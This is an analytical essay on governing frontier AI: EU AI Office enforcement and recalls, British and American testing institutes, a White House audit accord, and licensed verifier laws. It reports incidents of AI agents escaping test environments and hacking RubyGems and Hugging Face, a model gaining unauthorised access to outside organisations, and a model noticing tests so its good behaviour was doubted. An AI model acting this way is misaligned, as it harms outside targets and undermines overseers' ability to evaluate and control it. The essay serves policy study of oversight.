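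An urgent EU order could therefore arrive almost as suddenly as the American one that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. But the Commission would have to explain its reasons, and a court could review them. A legal challenge wouldn't automatically suspend the order, so the developer would also have to ask the court to suspend it.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts give a later date, probably because news agencies, including Radiocor in *AI*, were still reporting the requests on 1 September.

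More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. The Commission also questioned some developers of the most advanced models, whom Virkkunen did not name, about safety and security. It asked how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

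Virkkunen said that some developers got no formal request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies outside these informal talks. Talking first saves everyone time, but the fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests, so the developers in closest contact with the office may have faced the least risk for giving vague answers.

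The Commission's tone changed on 11 September, when researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists the same day that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission has since admitted that OpenAI never filed the incident report the act required (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for ignoring it.

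In October the office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two other incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The office had decided that the documents both companies volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

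By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in Stanciuc's (2026) *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

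Starting with questions is defensible, because the Commission needs a solid record to win in court and losing its first big case would hurt its credibility. But OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and nearly five months later the public doesn't know whether the Commission thinks the company broke the law.

### Models that are still in testing

The Commission may be moving slowly partly because it's unclear whether the act covers these incidents. They happened during testing, and the act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the act is a product law built around ideas like "placing on the market". Its powers are hard to apply to a model that nobody can buy yet, even if that model has broken into a real company's computers.

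The Commission replies that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would avoid the exemption by focusing on how the developer managed the risk, whether or not the model was on sale.

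The Commission's reading makes more sense as safety policy, because a risk assessment that began only at release would miss some of the worst dangers. It is unclear whether judges will accept that reading. If they don't, Europe will have a gap like the one that allowed thalidomide to be distributed as a "research" drug.

Even a recall has limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can respond by saying it has shut down the offending model and moved on to another. He thinks regulators should ask what would prevent the next incident, and suggests they could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem.

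### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Federal Aviation Administration had slightly more people supervising safety work at Boeing alone before the 737 MAX crashes, while the EU unit has to deal with every developer of advanced models that sells in Europe. It also has to cover dangers as different as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and its findings need to withstand legal challenges from developers.

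The Commission can hire outside experts to help the unit, and the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. The figure of 36 therefore understates the number of people who could examine a model. But someone in the office still has to decide what to test and judge whether the results are any good.

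Staffing matters more because the law caps the fines. As an invented example, suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion finds a dangerous flaw, and disclosing it would cost €100 million in lost European sales. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If the office has a 10% chance of discovering the flaw on its own, the expected fine for hiding it is at most €60 million, so a developer that cares only about money keeps quiet. At a 20% chance, the expected fine could reach €120 million, which is more than disclosure would cost. The Commission can't raise the maximum fine without a new law, but it can hire more inspectors.

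Several campaign groups made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises. They argued that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but does not have enough political backing, resources or technical expertise.

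### Independence and democratic control

Benifei's call for political backing points to the main argument against putting the office inside the Commission, which also negotiates trade deals and promotes European industry. Most of the leading models come from American companies, and the EU had two plans in November 2026 that a recall could upset. It was seeking a global AI agreement with Washington, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss the pace of AI.

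An earlier case suggests this worry is realistic. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising business when its trade commissioner reportedly objected, because the EU was waiting for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. After a delay of a few days, the Commission imposed the fine of €2.95 billion, and President Trump threatened to retaliate. No one knows how many weaker cases were dropped before reaching that stage.

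Industrial policy could push the other way. The AI Office works on innovation as well as enforcement, and Virkkunen's title includes "technological sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. If the Commission recalled an American model, a European rival such as Mistral would gain customers, and Americans might dismiss even a correct finding as protectionism. If the Commission left the model on the market, Europeans might suspect it had done so as part of a trade deal.

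The first argument for keeping the office inside the Commission is accountability. The European Parliament can summon Virkkunen to explain a decision, and it can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though it can't remove one commissioner on its own. Still, a recall could hurt thousands of businesses that rely on a model, so it is reasonable to want someone with a political mandate to answer for it.

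EU law also favours giving these powers to the Commission. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that a European institution could not hand broad policy choices to an outside body. Later rulings allow EU agencies to make binding decisions within tight limits, so the law doesn't rule out an independent AI agency. But deciding that a model is too dangerous to sell takes a lot of judgement, and developers would probably challenge an agency's right to do it. They can't easily make that argument against the Commission, which has been fining large companies for decades.

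Central banks show why a government might give up control over some decisions. But a separate AI agency would also need its own budget and staff, and a government can weaken it by refusing to pay for them. Poland's planned national AI commission lost some of its intended independence after objections to its budget. Other countries have been slow to set up supervision. By March 2026, only eight EU members had told the European Commission who their central contact for enforcing the AI Act would be, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

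The Commission's legal weight is probably worth more than the independence of a new agency, at least while the powers are untested. The office could still separate its findings from the politics by publishing its evaluators' conclusions, without the dangerous details, before commissioners decide what to do. A commissioner who overruled the evaluators to protect a trade deal would then have to do so publicly.

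### Alarms from outside

The act gives outsiders some ways to push the office to act. One is a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, chaired by the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the Commission should class the model as a systemic-risk model. It has to give reasons for an alert, and the Commission can respond by requesting information or testing the model.

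The Commission doesn't have to do either. The US Food and Drug Administration can also ignore its outside advisers, but when it did so over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, everyone could see it. An alert that stays private would put much less pressure on the Commission. The panel is also not entirely separate from the office's work, because the Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate models. That saves time, but an expert who raised an alert might end up testing whether it was justified.

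Members of the public can report suspected violations through one of three complaint channels. Companies that build products on someone else's model can use another to complain that its developer has broken the rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. These companies may notice problems early because they use the model every day, but may be reluctant to accuse a supplier they depend on. If such a complaint leads to a formal case, the Commission must hear from the company again before dropping the case.

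The third channel is a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI developers. Unlike a pilot who reports a mistake, an AI whistleblower is usually reporting the employer, so it makes sense to report directly to the enforcer. EU law forbids employers to retaliate against people who report violations of the act. But many of the people who know most about the leading models work in California, where they may struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer.

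## Voluntary AI testing and auditing in the United States and Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models, sometimes before release, but they need the developer's permission. The European Commission, by contrast, can order a developer to let experts test its model. Neither AISI nor CAISI can fine a developer or delay a launch. They have even less power than the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena evidence.

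### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023, when it hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers. Its staff test whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons, whether models might escape human control, and how easily users can get past the models' safeguards.

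CAISI has a similar history. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security. Congress did not create the office, so an administration can change its job or silence it without a vote in Congress, as officials did in June 2026.

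At Bletchley, leading developers had agreed that governments should test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed AISI anything close to pre-release testing. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. Access then improved, and by the end of the year British and American testers had jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But in 2025 Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public, as the company confirmed to *Time*. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and AISI could not make it do more.

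When developers cooperate, the results can be good. In 2025 OpenAI let both institutes attack ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that could let an outsider take control of the computer the agent was using, and its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. Developers may find it easier to invite in a tester who can't punish them, much as pilots speak more freely to NASA than to the Federal Aviation Administration. But OpenAI had strong reasons to fix these flaws and could do so quickly, so the case is a poor guide to how a company would respond to a finding that required a three-month delay.

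AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. But for one type of biological misuse, the expert time they needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. So some developers had improved their safeguards, although the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from AISI's tests.

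The institutes have been careful about naming the models they test. When AISI published its first results in May 2024, it identified the five models only by colours, so customers could not use the results to choose between them. Both institutes did name the models in their joint reports later that year. CAISI was much blunter about the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. It reported that when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to test them and didn't risk losing future access.

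The American arrangements became less transparent in 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, the most capable AI models. The framework was confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president in September to publish it because it gave the government priority access to new models. Some secrecy about test results is reasonable, but secret rules are harder to defend because outsiders can't tell whether a developer has refused the government something it had agreed to provide.

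### Limits that evaluators report

In their first joint reports, the two institutes warned that their findings were preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. Private evaluators have given similar warnings. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 for a relatively short time, using only simple software to help the model carry out tasks. METR expected that the model would have performed better if METR had put more effort into the tests.

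A short test can easily miss a real danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has a 10% chance each week of finding a serious flaw. Its chance of finding the flaw is about 27% within three weeks and about 65% within ten. A clean report after three weeks is therefore weak evidence of safety, even from an honest, skilled team.

Evaluators also depend on what companies tell them and allow them to publish. In August 2025 METR published an assessment of GPT-5 that relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model. METR disclosed that, because it had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR avoids Arthur Andersen's main conflict of interest because it doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs developers to invite it back.

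Sometimes a model's own behaviour makes it hard to evaluate. In early 2026 Apollo Research, a British evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for signs that it might deceive its users or pursue its own aims. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo doubted that its good behaviour meant much. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic reported this in the document it published with the model. An evaluator with a fee and a contractual deadline might have found it harder to deliver no result.

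### What a credible audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for improving on current practice. Several of its many authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that test models, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but the authors are unusually frank about what today's audits can't establish. They describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

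| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the company as a whole | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | More assurance than level 2, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
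| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For now, no AI auditor can promise that a determined developer hasn't fooled it. Boeing deceived even the Federal Aviation Administration, which has far stronger legal powers. Level 2 would still be a large improvement, because a company would have to keep its story consistent across documents, computer records and interviews with staff.

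That is why depth of access matters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see the inside of the model, how it was trained, how the company divides its computing power between projects, and the records of the company's safety decisions. Records of computing use could expose a large training run that the company hadn't mentioned. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

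They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a test of the finished product would have come too late to stop the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face.

Developers also change their models and the surrounding software constantly, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions no longer apply. Under this rule, the original assessment of the 737 MAX's flight-control software would have lapsed as soon as Boeing changed the design. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture at intervals, return after a new release or serious incident, and use automatic checks in between.

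To keep auditors independent, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that all audits use standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, a rule that might have prevented the leak of inspection plans to KPMG. They would also like to find alternatives to payment by the developer, and to have a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB supervise everyone. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a supervisor would also need protection from political pressure.

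### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team at each company to monitor them, independent audits, and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) wrote that the message to the companies was, in short, to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

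The accord set no dates. On 3 December the White House published some that it had agreed with the companies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

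The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before they finish writing the standards. An auditor may have little to measure a company against until the standards are finished, and may then be measuring it against rules it wrote for itself.

The accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, as Stan points out, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It also doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. She gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's safeguards, agrees to a narrow review and then approves them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would gain if the government required accredited assessors. Her example is still fair, since after Enron Congress barred auditors from doing most kinds of consulting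 for the companies they audit, for much the same reason.

Each company will largely decide how much the auditors see. If they find a problem, the company's internal team is supposed to deal with it while the board committee oversees the response. None of the commitments with a deadline requires the company to tell the government or the public, or to delay a release. The auditors are at the first step on the ladder of powers, since they observe and report privately to the company that hired them.

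### Why start with promises?

The best argument for a voluntary start is speed. The companies are due to hire auditors about three months after signing, while *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted in early December that Congress had passed no new law since the calls for regulation in September. Auditing methods are also immature. If Congress wrote today's methods into law, it might require companies to keep passing tests that are no longer informative. Early audits could show which kinds of access are useful and how much a thorough audit costs.

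Competition may also help. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good practices spread when they attract talented people. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's success, but the mechanism is plausible. Anthropic has also started working with outside evaluators embedded in the company.

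The mechanism works less well for practices that would make a company lose its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public while its chief executive proposed the rules. In ARI (2026), organisations including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". They wrote this before the accord, but its audits also reach only as far as the companies allow.

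Amodei accepts much of this criticism. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. If six companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a burdensome promise, and they decide independently, the chance that all six keep it is only about 53%. In practice their decisions are linked, since a company that sees a rival break its promise has less reason to keep its own. The accord also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign it, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

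Self-policing also failed the American audit profession, whose peer reviews did not catch the problems at Arthur Andersen. Lawmakers should therefore give the voluntary AI audits a short trial before deciding what to require, and the auditors should publish enough for outsiders to judge the results. Otherwise Congress will learn little from the audits beyond the fact that companies hired auditors.

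### Amodei's plan for compulsion

Amodei published his essay on 30 November 2026 and called it an early outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
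- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators embedded in each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls.
- A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. A much more capable model might have to wait before it could help to build the next one.
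- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

This would move the government from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had made a similar complaint about the June order against Fable 5.

A legal requirement might lengthen the waiting period. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. A company that waits alone lets its rivals get ahead, so even one that wants a long wait may choose a short one until the law binds everybody. Anthropic did delay training its next model from November to January, so it will sometimes accept a disadvantage. Outsiders can't tell how long it would have waited if a rival had been about to overtake it.

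Anthropic had earlier proposed a narrower power to block models in a confidential draft bill it showed to lawmakers, which Politico described in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. On the public evidence, the June order against Anthropic's model would probably not have met that test. "Unacceptable risk", the standard in Amodei's essay, is much broader, and a court would need the law to define it.

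The draft bill also let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule would stop developers from paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator hoping for next year's contract would still have Arthur Andersen's reason to go easy on a client, unless someone else chose the evaluator, as in Gujarat. The bill's better safeguard was a duty to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, so the company could no longer keep the worst findings to itself.

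Developers' proposals have often combined federal oversight with limits on state laws. One leading developer's June blueprint would have made CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models but also overridden state laws after copying parts of them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws too. In November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), although he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate.

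### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, he argued, while the approach would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.1%. For one with $50 million, it is 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

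Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, said that Anthropic had long supported regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. This shows that its support isn't new, but it doesn't answer the point about costs. A better answer is that the plan covers frontier models, so a business adapting a small model should be exempt if Congress defines "frontier" carefully. But VandeHei and Allen say that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks's objection becomes stronger as a law covers more of these smaller models.

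His objection is strongest for a start-up that wants to train its own frontier model. Congress could reduce the burden by charging fees in proportion to revenue, or by paying for the tests with a levy on the largest developers. It could also keep developers from choosing the testers or writing the standards. Rivals who thought the rules favoured Anthropic could then at least complain to a neutral body.

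Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

### A federal safety board

Democratic senators Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Mark Warner of Virginia have proposed a federal AI safety board. Schatz argued in an interview that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Congress passed its main drug laws only after such disasters.

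A board established by law would be harder to silence than CAISI, because an administration couldn't abolish it or rewrite its duties without Congress. But its members might be easier to replace, because *Trump v. Slaughter* probably lets the president fire them at will if the board writes binding rules or takes developers to court.

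## Licensed private AI verifiers: California, Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 doesn't specify who is qualified to audit them. A government can decide who is qualified by licensing private auditors and withdrawing the licence from any that do bad work. American lawmakers call an officially approved auditor of this kind an independent verification organization (IVO). In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws that provide for IVOs, and members of both parties proposed a national system in the House of Representatives.

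### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Under their scheme, the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients don't meet the target.

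The case for this scheme rests mostly on expertise. Officials understand the largest models less well than the developers do, and detailed rules may be out of date before they take effect. A private regulator can pay higher salaries and change its tests without waiting for a new law. But even supporters leave some decisions to elected governments. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, argues in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only a government can legitimately set the outcomes AI must meet, and only a government can hold every developer to a minimum standard.

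Measuring the result is harder for AI than for cars. Car accidents are common enough to count, but AI catastrophes should be so rare that a careless verifier can look as good as a careful one for years. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two verifiers have five clients each. The careful one keeps each client's risk of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, while the careless one lets it reach 1%. After five years, the careful verifier has a 98% chance of a clean record, but the careless one still has a 78% chance. The government therefore has to judge verifiers by their methods, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

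The policy analyst Dean Ball suggested a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's mandatory scheme. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that a developer that chose to meet a licensed private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of a model. Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay by the legal research institute LawAI, which opposes letting developers choose their verifiers. California began with Ball's approach.

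### How California's bill lost its reward

An early version of state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, would have had the attorney general license private certifiers. If a certified AI product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a defence in court unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of that version, called this near-total immunity. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts it on the road anyway. If the car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer.

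The committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. The safeguards against this were weak, because a certifier would audit its own independence and the attorney general could not change the certifier's plan. Fathom, which sponsored the bill and hoped to work as a certifier, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

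McNerney agreed to weaken the protection in April 2025. Courts would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could overcome this with evidence. Later drafts dropped the presumption too. By the summer of 2026, SB 813 proposed a seven-member state commission to write AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to do this for fields as different as healthcare and transport, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

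Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. LawAI's essay predates the signing and describes the bill as having failed. The final text, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains neither the commission nor the presumption. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for removing them. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may take market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

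No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. The provision is fairer to injured people than the first draft, but it also removes most of a developer's reason to pay for an assessment that might turn out badly.

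Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors may not review their own work. They can't assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for the matter being audited. People working on an audit may not look for a job with the client until the audit ends. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months afterwards. That rule would have been useful, because auditors who hope to work for a client soon have a reason to please it during the audit.

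AB 1405 lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct to the state, and protects auditors' employees who do so. The agency can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of the new ones on independence and reports.

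The two laws at least create a list of auditors to hire. Before they passed, business groups had described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent", with no settled standards for audits or auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards more compulsory audits. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but that California had moved in the right direction. California's system will take years to build. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The criteria are due a year later, and the register a year after that.

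### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut kept some of the legal benefit that California gave up. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multiyear pilot in which the consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. According to LawAI, a certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability.

Starting small makes sense because a department can watch five verifiers much more closely than fifty. The pilot could also show whether developers will accept a real inspection in return for limited legal help, which California's law can't test. But catastrophes are too rare for the pilot to show whether certificates prevent them. The department would learn more by having a second team repeat some of the assessments and comparing the results.

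### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a national version with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. It had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

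The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest AI developers to hire an IVO. The requirement would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would fall far below these thresholds, which partly answers David Sacks's complaint that safety rules keep out small rivals.

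Developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion over those three years would need a yearly audit, which an unlicensed auditor could do. That auditor would check whether the company follows its published safety plan. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough. The assessment covers models that the developer uses only internally, so it avoids the gap that may weaken the EU's powers over models still in testing.

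"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model could pass. Many people would refuse that bet, especially if the benefits went mainly to the developer and its customers. In regulatory markets, the government is supposed to make this choice. The bill instead has each IVO propose its own measures and methods for an official to approve, so much of a political decision could end up in a technical document.

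#### Access and reports

An IVO could demand unredacted documents and records, and access to staff and computer systems. The developer could set reasonable security rules, and the IVO would have to describe any important limit on what it saw. A developer that denied access or failed to hire an IVO could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. Under the White House accord, an auditor can report to the company alone. If new information undermines an earlier finding of safety, the IVO has seven days to send an updated report.

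Within 30 days of a regular report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with sensitive details removed. It must also tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO must give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill fines a developer for failing to respond but not for rejecting the recommendations, though regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

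#### Licences and immunity

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the IVOs. Under an earlier draft from June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed them. The change moves the job from a technical centre to an official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints.

The regulations must require the under secretary to revoke a licence if, among other things, an IVO:

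- submitted a misleading plan, or departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- lost its independence from the AI industry;
- uses methods that new technology has made obsolete;
- verified models that turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The last ground is the most useful because it gives an IVO a reason to report bad findings in writing. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. The bill's wording seems to allow a different IVO to do the extra assessment, which would work like the re-checks of pollution auditors in Gujarat, although the bill doesn't require any of these assessments to be random.

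Losing its licence is almost the only sanction an IVO faces, because nobody could normally sue it over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost $50 million in a cyberattack could not sue an IVO that had deliberately covered up the danger, unless someone was killed or seriously injured.

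There is a reasonable case for giving verifiers some protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm and few would enter the business if they had to bear that risk. But a cap on damages would also solve this problem, and it would leave careless verifiers with something to lose. The developer, at least, could still be sued, whereas California's first draft protected the developer.

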